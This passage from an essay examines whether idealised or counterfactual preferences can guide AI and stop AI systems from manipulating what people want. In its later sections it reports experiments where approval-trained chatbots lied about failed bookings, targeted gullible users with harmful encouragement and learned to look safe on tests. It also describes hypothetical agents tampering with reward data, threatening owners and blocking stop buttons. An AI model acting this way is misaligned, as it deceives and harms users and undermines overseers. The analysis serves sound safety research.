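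Other tests compare language models with simpler statistical methods. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. One baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic features. No model beat the strongest statistical method at predicting individuals' answers, and on values the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) similarly found, with 37 models and 263 Lithuanian employees, that statistical methods without a language model matched or beat the models.

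Models do somewhat better when they have more of a person's own answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 of each respondent's answers to a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict 14 others. The best model was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for always guessing the most common answer and 58 per cent for a statistical method trained on about 960 respondents. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the models averaged 23 per cent and the statistical method 56 per cent. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on that question. They also gave the models the whole population's distribution of answers to each question, which nobody has for k*.

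Newer models may do better at all this, although Chen and colleagues found that the larger models they tested did not fix the failures.

### Changing the description

To get an answer for k*, a researcher would have to change the institutions in the model's instructions and see how the simulated women's answers change. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that simulated traders did behave differently under different rules of exchange. But models can respond far too strongly. Chen and colleagues found that political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. If a model exaggerates the effects of institutions as it does those of politics, it could make a small effect of lifting the ban look like a large change in what women want.

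*Plausible but Not Valid* reports a more encouraging result. Changing the job role or education in an employee's profile moved the simulated answers in the same direction as the real differences between groups, and by a similar amount. But those are differences between people who already had different jobs or schooling. Managers may differ from other staff because management changes them, or because of who becomes a manager. A model can reproduce the difference perfectly by learning which answers are associated with which jobs, so a researcher who reads it as the effect of promotion makes the same mistake as one who surveys the emigrants.

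Models can also produce false effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model.

Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions that would together justify replacing human answers with simulated ones. First, the model must not have been trained on any of the situations the researcher wants to generalise to, since its success on familiar cases would overstate its ability. Second, its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In one simulation they describe, labels that were 90 per cent accurate biased an estimate by roughly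 30 per cent, because a few errors in the same direction add up.

They prefer a method that collects real answers from some people, measures the model's errors on those answers, and uses the errors to correct its other predictions. This works well when the people are available. For k*, the researcher would need real answers from women living under k*, and a representative sample of those answers would already largely solve the problem.

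### Has anyone tested a model on conditions it had never met?

Tests on new situations are rare. Hullman and colleagues report that in a recent review only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions on novel scenarios with people's. *General Social Agents* (2025) tuned simulated players on an existing game about strategic reasoning, checked them on related games, and then compared them with people playing games that had never appeared before. This is a real test of generalisation, but the people who played had grown up under existing institutions, and a new game changes only what they should do while playing it.

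Predicting attitudes towards an unexpected event is a little closer to predicting what people would want under untried institutions. *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) found that models adapted to particular news sources helped to predict attitudes towards COVID-19. The original model's training data included no news from 2020, though it did include Wikipedia articles about earlier epidemics. But the successful predictions came after researchers had trained the model further on news coverage, and no news coverage from k* exists to train on.

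None of these studies validates a model's answers for people raised under institutions absent from its training text, and none could do so for institutions that nobody has lived under. Researchers could instead train a model only on text written before 1989, tell it that Germany would reunify, and compare its predictions with what East Germans told interviewers in 1997. Finding enough text and keeping later knowledge out would be hard. If the model did well on many such changes, its forecast for k* would deserve some trust, provided k* resembled the changes tested. Forecasts for radically new institutions would be the hardest to justify this way.

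### What trying the institutions would settle

An experiment could reveal some of what we don't know about k*. The government could lift the ban in randomly chosen towns and ask women there what they want. Their answers would no longer be data from k₀, and could rule out most of the range from 0 to 100 per cent. A trial in a few towns might still mislead, because the women would have relatives and employers elsewhere who still lived under the ban, and a want that spreads by imitation might not take hold until the ban was lifted nationwide.

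If the whole country adopted k* and 55 per cent of women eventually wanted paid work, the survey would answer the original question about the distribution, at least for the women then living. It would not show how many of them would have had different wants under the ban. Suppose the earlier 30 per cent is still a good estimate of how many of these women would have wanted paid work under k₀. Then "always" could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent, and "only under k*" anything from 25 to 55. If "always" is 30 per cent, every woman who would have wanted paid work under the ban also wants it under k*, and another 25 per cent want it only under k*. If "always" is 0, none of the 55 per cent who want paid work under k* would have wanted it under the ban, and the 30 per cent who would have wanted it under the ban do not want it under k*.

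Medical researchers have the same difficulty after a randomised trial, because they never see the same patient both with and without the vaccine. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that assuming monotonicity means assuming that treatment harms nobody. For the women, the equivalent assumption gives 30 per cent "always", 25 per cent "only under k*" and 45 per cent "never". Without it, researchers generally get only ranges, such as those *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) credits to Jin Tian and Judea Pearl.

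Interviewing the same women before and after the ban ends would help if nothing else that affected their wants changed in between. But this shows only how adults respond to new institutions. To learn what a woman would have wanted had she grown up under k*, researchers would need to compare the goals she would have after two different childhoods. She has only one childhood, so they can observe at most one of those goals.

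## Would full information or long reflection reveal what people really want?

Nobody can raise the woman again, but an inquirer could try to work out what she would want, as she is now, if she knew more and had longer to think. Idealised preferences are what a person would want with full information, clear reasoning or long reflection. The most influential theories that tie welfare to wants use these preferences. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. His lack of interest doesn't show that eating it would do him no good, and the woman's lack of interest in paid work may be similar. The approach appeals to people who dislike paternalism because she, or at least a better-informed version of her, still has the final say.

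### Four better-informed judges

John Stuart Mill gave an early version in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is better, he would ask people who have experienced both and can still enjoy both, leaving aside any preference that comes from a sense of duty. The woman can't be a competent judge in this sense, because she has never had a job. A neighbour who worked abroad and came home could be, though she may differ from those who stayed in whatever made her leave. Mill also thought people can lose their capacity for the finer pleasures through lack of use, and he didn't trust the verdicts of people who had lost it. So if the neighbour says she was happier at home, an inquirer has to decide whether she can still enjoy both ways of life before relying on her answer.

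In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive what he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, while nobody praises her, shames her or uses their authority to influence her. Brandt expected this to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs or a few untypical experiences, and those that a child picks up from other people's attitudes. If a woman dislikes the idea of having a job only because her mother sneered at women who had one, her dislike might fade. But some childhood attitudes may be too deep to fade, and Brandt accepted that a desire that survives is rational however the person acquired it.

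Harsanyi's "true" preferences also require a suitable state of mind, which could rule out a refusal the woman gave in panic or despair. For social decisions, Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. A husband's spiteful wish to keep his wife poor would be excluded, but her wish to obey him would stay because it isn't malicious.

What a fully informed person wants for herself may not suit someone who knows less, and Peter Railton's version allows for this. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the latter's circumstances. An informed version of the woman might know that she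 would love a job and still advise her not to want one while the ban lasts, because wanting it would only make her miserable. This could be good advice under the ban, but it doesn't show what she would want without it.

### What would information leave in place?

Suppose the woman avoids work because she believes it makes women infertile. Evidence can correct that factual error. Now suppose she wants to be a good wife and thinks a good wife keeps house. She could learn what jobs pay, how wives live in other countries and how her own parents taught her this ideal, and still hold it, because it doesn't depend on a mistake about any of those facts.

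Anita Superson made this objection in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005). Tests like Brandt's remove a desire if it depends on ignorance, bad reasoning or mental illness. But a woman may want to serve her husband because oppression has taught her that she matters less than he does. She can have this desire even if she knows all the ordinary facts, reasons well and is sane, so it passes the tests. Superson proposed adding a condition, inspired by Kant, that the person must appreciate her own equal worth.

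A defender of the tests can reply that full information includes much that few people have ever thought about vividly, such as what it is like to have money of one's own, who gains from the woman's obedience, and how she would have felt if her brother had received the same upbringing. Many deformed desires might not survive this information. If hers did, the defender could say, she would have as good a claim to it as anyone has to any desire. This reply is convincing about women who have never heard the case against the ban. It is weaker for the proud housewife who has heard it many times, and nobody can give her full information to find out whether her desire would survive. Superson's extra condition would probably rule out her desire, but it adds a moral truth to the test, so the test no longer relies only on facts and the woman's own wants.

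Even direct experience may help less than the pineapple example suggests, because it shows people only what they like given their current tastes and concerns. A month in an office would show the woman whether she likes the work given her current concerns, which may include shame at sitting among men she doesn't know.

The difference matters for estimating what people would want under other institutions. Let Iᵢ(k) be what person i would want if she grew up under institutions k and then received full information. Idealisation removes the influence of her upbringing only if

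Iᵢ(k₀) = Iᵢ(k*),

so that she would end up wanting the same things whether she grew up with the ban or without it. Suppose that 30 of 100 women want paid work under the ban, and that full information would raise the number to 50. If the same women had grown up under k* and then received full information, perhaps 75 would want it. An inquirer who reports that 50 women "really" want paid work has corrected for their ignorance but not for their upbringing. The two numbers might turn out to be equal, but the definition of full information doesn't guarantee it.

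### Would the woman have reason to listen?

Connie Rosati questioned the informed self's authority in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To know what many different lives are like, a person may need experiences and traits she lacks, and acquiring them could change her personality. An informed self who has lived as a surgeon, a nun and a gambler may find the woman's house unbearably dull. The woman could reasonably ask why the tastes of someone so different should decide what is good for her.

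Railton's version partly answers this objection, since the adviser says what she would want for the woman in her actual position, and can allow for the woman not sharing her boredom. People also often defer to someone who resembles a better-informed version of themselves, as when a woman asks a friend who has already moved to the city what she wishes she had known. Such deference works best for modest changes. Rosati later suggested that a person's informed reactions bear on her good only if she would, under ordinary good conditions for thinking, care about what she would want when so informed. This condition would exclude advisers whose outlook is alien to her, but a woman who thinks it shameful to work among men might also reject any adviser who has done it.

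Sobel himself had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that no single adviser could take in all the lives she has to compare. For example, part of the experience of living in a traditional Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are like. An adviser who has already lived in New York can't experience Amish life in that way. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she still has to compare them from some standpoint, and each life gave her a different one. The woman's contentment at home raises the same difficulty, because it may depend partly on never having had anything else.

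Perhaps an adviser doesn't need to compare every possible life. She could compare two lives that are really open to the woman, learn a good deal about each, and accept that some comparisons have no answer. Knowing that a mine will collapse is enough to advise against working in it. This reply defends much ordinary advice, but it gives up the claim that we could determine everything about a person's good from one fully informed standpoint.

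David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone who thinks that wants determine what is good for people should idealise those wants at all. A new battery can make a watch more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If something is good for the woman because she wants it, her wants can't be inaccurate in this way, and improving them looks like an attempt to reach an answer that someone already had in mind. Sobel replies that information shows her what she is choosing between. A tester can ask someone to clear her palate between ice creams without having any view about which flavour she should prefer. This is a good reason to tell the woman what a job would be like, but a weaker reason to make her calmer, kinder or less attached to tradition before asking what she wants.

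### Extrapolating humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI far more intelligent than people should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He meant this as a starting procedure, which could be rewritten or replaced if people would want that under the same conditions.

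Extrapolation means predicting how people's wants would change with these improvements. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this gives him box B. In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he thinks is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow. The AI predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants.

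The woman may also have wishes about her own character. If she is ashamed of wanting a job and wants to be rid of the shame, the AI would remove it and might find that she wants the job. If she wishes she were more obedient, the same rule could make the extrapolated woman more obedient than the actual one.

"Grown up further together" raises a different problem. Yudkowsky includes it because people change one another's minds, and he doesn't want to extrapolate each person in isolation. But to predict how people would influence one another for another fifty years, the AI has to predict or assume what laws, families and schools they would have. If the prediction includes the ban, another generation of girls grows up under it. If the ban ends in the prediction, the AI needs a reason to leave it out. Yudkowsky allows people's wishes to exclude some social influences, such as the most appealing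 trash television, but those wishes initially come from people who grew up under present institutions.

He uses three terms to describe how far an extrapolation deserves trust. Spread means a person's future wants are unpredictable, as when she has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle means she contradicts herself, as when she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a want at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible. He thinks a distant self should have strong power to warn against things but much less to demand them.

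Extrapolated wants are coherent when they agree strongly, are fairly predictable and free of contradiction, and don't meet strong opposition. Coherence isn't decided by majority vote, since Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but if each member of the larger group counted for 1 and each member of the smaller group for 8, the smaller group would win by 80 to 60.

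If adaptation weakens people's wants, as Sen thought, weighting by strength gives less weight to people who have adapted. Suppose 50 women would want paid work with strength 2 after the AI corrects their factual mistakes, while 30 men want to keep them out of it with strength 4. The men win by 120 to 100. If growing up without the ban would have given the women's wants a strength of 3, the women would have won by 150 to 120. The AI can only prevent this if it restores the strength that the women's wants have lost, which requires more than telling them facts. In the same paper, Yudkowsky reconsiders his weighting rules and decides that the starting procedure might not need them, but it would still have to combine people's wants somehow.

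People may never agree on some matters, even in their extrapolated wants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, would have the AI leave such matters alone. If people all wanted it to save them from extinction but disagreed about pizza toppings, it should prevent the extinction and let them choose their own toppings. If nothing coheres, Yudkowsky thinks the attempt should fail safely, because humanity may not want anything in this sense. He would then let the programmers try a few other reasonable definitions. But they would have to judge which ones are reasonable, and he warns against trying sixteen to find one they like.

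### Who counts at the start?

Before extrapolating anyone, the programmers have to choose whose wants to include. Arbital recommends everyone now alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, because this is a simple line that people can agree on without fighting over control. It leaves out animals and the dead. The living, once extrapolated, can still give others a say if they think others deserve one, whereas including other species from the start might make a mistake permanent. A critic in the comments doubts that the line is so obvious. Someone could propose counting everyone who has ever lived, a rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, and the critic thinks no option stands out enough to end the argument.

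The choice matters here because institutions affect who is alive as well as what people want. The AI would extrapolate the wants of living men but not those of their missing sisters, the millions of women whom Sen counted as missing from India's population. The living might decide to speak for these women, but only if they came to care about doing so.

Yudkowsky rejects the simpler plan of extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish. He argues that a six-month-old infant extrapolated alone might never come to want an ordinary human life, because nothing in its mind at that age requires one. Including other people's wishes solves that problem but lets a majority overrule a minority. He admits that 80 per cent of people might vote to take away the other 20 per cent's say, but he refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent this because he expects he would get some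 of the rights wrong.

He suggests instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the result and either let the AI proceed or switch it off. Arbital imagines that the ancient Greeks had built such a machine, looked at its output and found no glorious deaths in battle. They might have been horrified and stopped it. A judge from the woman's town might likewise stop a future in which wives go out to work. Without a judge, though, nobody would catch a disastrous error in the machine.

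### Who chooses how to idealise?

The order in which a person learns things may also change what she ends up wanting. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic, and an altruist who knows it would convert her too. Her idealised self will say the book opened her eyes if she has read it, but may call it brainwashing if she hasn't. The woman could similarly reach different views of the same facts depending on whether she first read the memoirs of a happy doctor or those of a happy housewife.

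Anyone who holds that her idealised wants *make* things good for her therefore needs a way to choose the right kind of idealisation. They can't just choose the one that finds the truth about her good, because on their theory no such truth exists until the idealisation is complete. Carlsmith considers other possible grounds for the choice.

Facts alone don't seem to determine which procedure would reveal what a person really wants. One candidate is to give her full information, but she would need a mind vastly larger than a human one to hold it, and she could develop into any of several fully informed beings who disagree with each other. Facts also don't determine how much weight she should give consistency against a strong intuition, or whether she judges better when calm than when angry.

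Her present values could determine the method of reflection, which fits the idea that she is the authority on her own life. But those values may conflict. They may also contain the mistakes that idealisation was supposed to correct, as when someone approves only of methods that protect what she already believes. A woman whose schooling taught her to trust the judgement of elders might choose a long conversation with the men who support the ban.

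If her idealised values choose how to idealise her, the argument is circular, because someone must already have made that choice. The requirement that her idealised self approve of the process that produced it is too easy to meet. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably make you approve of the brainwashing too.

Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He says the AI can't start with what a person would call wise if she were wiser, because it has no definition of "wiser" yet. It has to start with her present judgement of wisdom, work out how that would change as she learned more and thought faster, and repeat from there. He accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different stable endpoints, and is content with any of them as long as the world is a nice place to live. But people who disagree about women's work will also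 disagree about which of those worlds is nice.

Even one person's conflicting wants can leave an AI too much freedom to choose which to act on. *The self-unalignment problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant for a pleasant holiday with a partner. The AI predicts that after years of reflection the user would want to end the relationship, so it books somewhere horrible to cause the break-up. The post describes Yudkowsky's proposal as a promising attempt at the problem, but far from a definition engineers could use.

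Carlsmith allows that different procedures might still converge, or at least agree on enough. None of his plausible idealised selves wants to spend its life eating bricks, so he can treat that as a mistake without choosing between them. If nearly every reasonable way of informing the woman led her to reject being beaten, an inquirer could have considerable confidence in that result. Agreement about paid work seems less likely, since well-informed people with many options already differ about it.

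Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities, and that a person has to choose how far to trust them. This answer is appealing for someone reflecting on her own life, but an AI acting for millions of people can't wait for them all to choose their advisers, so its designers would have to make many of those choices for them.

### Informed preferences as an aim for AI

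Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as aims that designers could choose. He cites Sen's argument about adaptation as one reason not to rely on the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. An AI that learned from the woman's choices could mistake the effects of discrimination for her own wishes and help to prolong those effects.

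Relying on informed preferences would avoid many errors caused by ignorance or poor reasoning, but Gabriel sees two limits. Designers would have to correct the preferences they observe, so they could no longer claim to be simply learning from data. And, as Hume argued, a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while still wanting to harm herself or someone else. Better information might only help the woman who starves herself for her husband, and the man who wants her to, pursue that aim more efficiently.

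Gabriel therefore considers people's interests, including their health, education and relationships, which give an AI a reason to object to the woman's hunger whatever she says about it. But interests don't settle how to trade one person's good against another's, or what anyone has a right to. He ultimately favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair on reflection. Finding these would be much less demanding than predicting what everyone would eventually want, as Yudkowsky proposes, and it lets designers combine people's choices with limits that protect them. Still, people in the woman's town might reflect carefully and agree that the ban is fair. Designers who refused to help enforce it would then have to appeal to her interests or rights, and defend that appeal to people who had reflected and still disagreed.

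## Does giving an AI counterfactual human goals stop it from manipulating people?

An AI that has worked out what people want, or would want on reflection, may also be able to change what they want. Suppose an assistant plans a retired teacher's evenings. He values an evening of art at 6 and an evening of gambling at 2, but a few weeks of well-chosen messages from the assistant could raise the value he places on gambling to 10. Its designers score it by how much he values each evening at the time. If it changes his tastes and books gambling, he thanks it and it scores 10 an evening, compared with 6 if it leaves his tastes alone and books art.

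This is preference manipulation, and it can raise the assistant's total score even if changing him loses many points at first. If sending the messages loses the assistant 100 points, the extra 4 points an evening make up the loss after 25 evenings. An assistant that plans a year ahead would therefore send them, while one that plans only a fortnight ahead would leave him alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove more generally that if a single irreversible step would change what a person wants and raise the AI's average score afterwards, an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to take that step.

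The designers could instead score each evening by what the teacher would have wanted if the assistant had done nothing. Let V₀(x) be the value he would have put on an evening x in that case, and let Vₐ(x) be the value he puts on it after the assistant takes course of action a.

| What the assistant does | Score by Vₐ (his wants afterwards) | Score by V₀ (his wants without the assistant) |
|---|---|---|
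| Leaves his tastes alone and books art | 6 | 6 |
| Leaves his tastes alone and books gambling | 2 | 2 |
| Changes his tastes and books gambling | 10 | 2 |

The assistant gets the highest second score by booking art. V₀ describes a course of events in which the assistant does nothing, so nothing it actually does can change V₀. (Likewise, nothing you do now can change how your sister's life would have gone if you had never been born.) Sending the messages about gambling therefore wouldn't raise this score.

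### Chatbots trained on approval

Training on the first kind of score has led a model to influence users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. In one, the user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and can't see that the booking has failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who would reward it for doing so. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training.

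At first every simulated user gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two groups and gave the exploitable ones background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who read fifty random conversations would find, on average, one with an exploitable user.

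Adding safety data throughout training did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

These experiments are good evidence that rewarding a model for people's approval can teach it to influence those people. They are weaker evidence about real users, because language models played the users and Williams and colleagues describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Real people may be harder to influence, though Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The chatbot experiments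 also don't separate changes in what users want from changes in what they believe. A false report of a booking, for example, changes only what the user believes. The experiments did not test counterfactual goals, so they give a reason to want a remedy but no evidence that this one works.

### Taking future wants out of the score

One approach is to look for signs of manipulation. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Stuart Armstrong considers an AI that gets credit for maximising a goal if the human agrees to that goal. The AI does best by getting the human to agree to whichever goal is easiest to score highly on. Armstrong noticed that its choice of goal depends on arbitrary units. Suppose an assistant can convert a teacher from art to gambling, and gambling earns it 10 points an evening. If the designers halve that to 5, the assistant does better to leave him with art. If it couldn't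 change his tastes, halving the points would make no difference, because he would prefer art either way. So designers could vary the units and suspect manipulation if people end up with different values.

This might detect what Armstrong calls engineered fanatics, people an AI has remade to pursue one particular goal. But the assistant could instead turn the teacher into a yes-man, which would score well in almost any units. Armstrong mentions counterfactual preferences as a remedy, though he says it isn't fully clear how to define them.

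Bill Hibbard avoids part of that difficulty by using people's current wants, which an AI's future actions can't change either. In 2001 he proposed that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such a system could earn more reward by altering people to look happier. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) describes an AI that learns a model of the people around it. To judge a possible future, the AI lets simulated versions of today's people explore that future and rate it from 0 to 1. A simulation of the teacher as he is today might give a low rating to a future in which he happily plays roulette.

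Hibbard also limits the ratings to people who already exist, so the AI can't raise the score by creating people who are easy to please. He counts people who die as 0, so it can't gain by killing those who are hard to please.

Present wants go out of date, however. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern our world, so he has the AI relearn people's values regularly. But the people it learns from next year will have spent this year under its influence. If the AI takes the relearning into account when it plans, it also has a reason to keep people's values from changing, so that it will still serve today's values later.

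Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, handles updates differently. He describes an agent whose owners can replace its reward function through a terminal. The agent currently gets one point for each paperclip it makes. It can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a reward function that gives it 10^10,000 points. An ordinary planner would choose the terminal, and would even fight its owners for a 1 per cent chance of reaching the terminal.

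Holtman's agent instead plans in an imagined world where later changes at the terminal don't affect its score. In that world, using the terminal would gain the agent nothing and would mean making 10 fewer paperclips, so it makes the paperclips, and it does the same in the real world. If the owners enter a new reward function, the agent starts planning with that one. An assistant of this kind would book gambling if the teacher took it up on his own and asked for it, but it would gain nothing directly from persuading him to gamble.

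The AI could still have indirect reasons to control people. Holtman's agent might threaten its owners to force them to help make paperclips, and might first block access to its stop button so that the threat would work. It could also do harm because its model of the world is wrong or because it tries random actions to learn. Holtman thinks designers can reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

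A more general version of the idea comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, as people's preferences may be. The assistant's actions can affect its score by two routes: it can book something the teacher likes, or it can change what he likes. A path-specific objective counts only the first. If a is the action, ā is some default action and Z is the teacher's preferences, the score is

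U(a, Z_ā),

which means that the designers evaluate what a brings about using the preferences he would have had under ā. With "send no messages" as the default, converting him and booking roulette scores 2.

An AI with this objective may still change people's preferences as a side effect. Suppose the best art gallery in town is inside a casino, and the teacher values an evening there at 6 and one at the next best gallery at 5.9. The assistant sends him to the casino, and after a few months he is gambling heavily. His gambling neither raises nor lowers the assistant's score, which is based on the tastes he would have had without the visits. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if preferences are also "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable preference to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but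 survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but proving that something is stable remains an open problem.

Designers could also penalise side effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did this for the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. They trained a model to predict, before deployment, how a recommender system would change its users' preferences. They then penalised the system when the predicted changes differed from ones they treated as safe, such as those that would occur under random recommendations. In simulations, the penalty kept preference changes significantly closer to the safe ones. It might well apply to the casino gallery. But the method needs a model of how preferences produce choices, and researchers can check only whether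 that model predicts choices correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even perfect predictions would not establish what users wanted.

### The true counterfactual and the estimate

Nobody can observe what the teacher would have wanted without the assistant, so the designers have to estimate it. They might survey a thousand similar retired people who have no assistant and use the average answers, which are 6 for art and 2 for gambling. Whether the assistant can gain by tampering with this survey depends on its goal.

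If the AI's reward is whatever number the survey produces, it can gain a great deal by manipulating the survey. It could target the thousand strangers surveyed with casino advertising, bribe them, or edit the file of results. Once the survey gives gambling a score of 10, the AI can book gambling and receive a reward of 10 without changing the teacher's tastes.

If the AI's goal is to satisfy the teacher's true counterfactual wants, and the survey is only evidence about them, tampering with the survey makes the AI do worse. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he would have valued art at 6 and gambling at 2, and a 30 per cent chance of the reverse. Without the survey, its best choice is to book art, for an expected score of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If an honest survey would show for certain which he would have preferred, the AI's expected score rises to 6. Spoiling the survey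 would lower that score by 1.2, so the AI also has a reason to stop other people from tampering with it.

The second goal is easier to define than to build. Training rewards a system according to some recorded number, even if someone has tampered with that number. A system that learned to pursue the number would behave exactly like one that learned to pursue the true counterfactual until it had an opportunity to tamper.

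Collecting the data before the AI can act on the world would remove one opportunity for manipulation. Hibbard splits his system in two for this reason. The first part observes people for a fixed period and reports a model. He proves that it can't improve its result by reporting inaccurately, because the report comes too late to affect what it observed. The second part then acts on the model. But the data may contain mistakes. If a clerk has typed 12 instead of 2 for gambling, the AI will send the teacher to the casino every night until someone corrects the file.

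New data would correct the clerk's mistake, but the assistant would already have been active when the data was collected. The designers would need to keep a comparison group away from its influence. This is possible in a small trial but very difficult for a product that half the country uses, because people without an assistant have friends who use one and shop in the same towns as users.

Honest data may also not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify the path-specific effects their objective needs, except for effects over a single step. If the assistant's bookings gradually change who the teacher's friends are, and his friends affect both his evenings and his tastes, the designers need a causal model to separate these effects. If that model is wrong, an assistant with the right goal might supply the wrong evenings for years without tampering with anything.

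### What the baseline leaves in place

Designers estimate people's counterfactual goals under a specified condition, called the baseline. In most of these proposals, the baseline is a world in which the AI does nothing and everything else stays as it is. For the woman barred from paid work, that world still contains the ban, so an assistant scored by what she would want there helps her keep house and doesn't mention that the law is about to change. The assistant hasn't manipulated her, but it serves preferences that the ban may have produced.

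The designers could choose a baseline without either the AI or the ban. They would then have to estimate what she would have wanted under institutions she has never lived under. If they estimated that she would have wanted a job, the assistant might start arranging interviews for her even though she has told it she doesn't want a job. It would be hard to call that respecting her wants. The proposals aim to remove an AI's incentive to change people, and a baseline without the AI is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't also correct for how other institutions have shaped what people want.

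Even a baseline that removes only the AI is hard to specify when AI is everywhere. Suppose a company runs ten million copies of the assistant, and each copy uses a baseline that removes only itself. If together they make gambling slightly more fashionable as a side effect, each copy's baseline will include the influence of the others, so its user will appear to have valued gambling a little more anyway. The value a user places on gambling could rise from 2 to 7 over several years without any copy trying to raise it. Removing all the copies from the baseline would prevent this, but the designers would then have to ask what a twenty-year-old woman who learned to read with an AI tutor would want if she had been educated differently.

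The same baseline can discourage good influence. Suppose the teacher has never been to a chamber concert. He would value one at 2 now, but at 10 after a few visits. These are the same numbers as for gambling, so an assistant that has no reason to make him a gambler also has no reason to introduce him to chamber music. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a different story with the same mathematics as one of their examples can make the AI's influence seem desirable. They conclude that the formal structure of a problem sometimes isn't enough to identify the right objective.

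### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wants an AI should serve, and test them on three small examples. In the first, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original wants and 100 by the wants he has as a conspiracy theorist. In the second, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but will hate it if he becomes one. In the third, clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later.

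| Objective | Wants that determine the score | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Converting Bob costs 100 once and gains 100 each time after that, so it pays over three or more steps |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Converting Bob pays even in a single step, because his original wants don't count |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | It can lock in early wants, or make Derek a poet and keep him one |
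| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | It gives no credit for improving on those wants, and can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current wants, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often the AI can comply only by doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current wants, with no regard for the future | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
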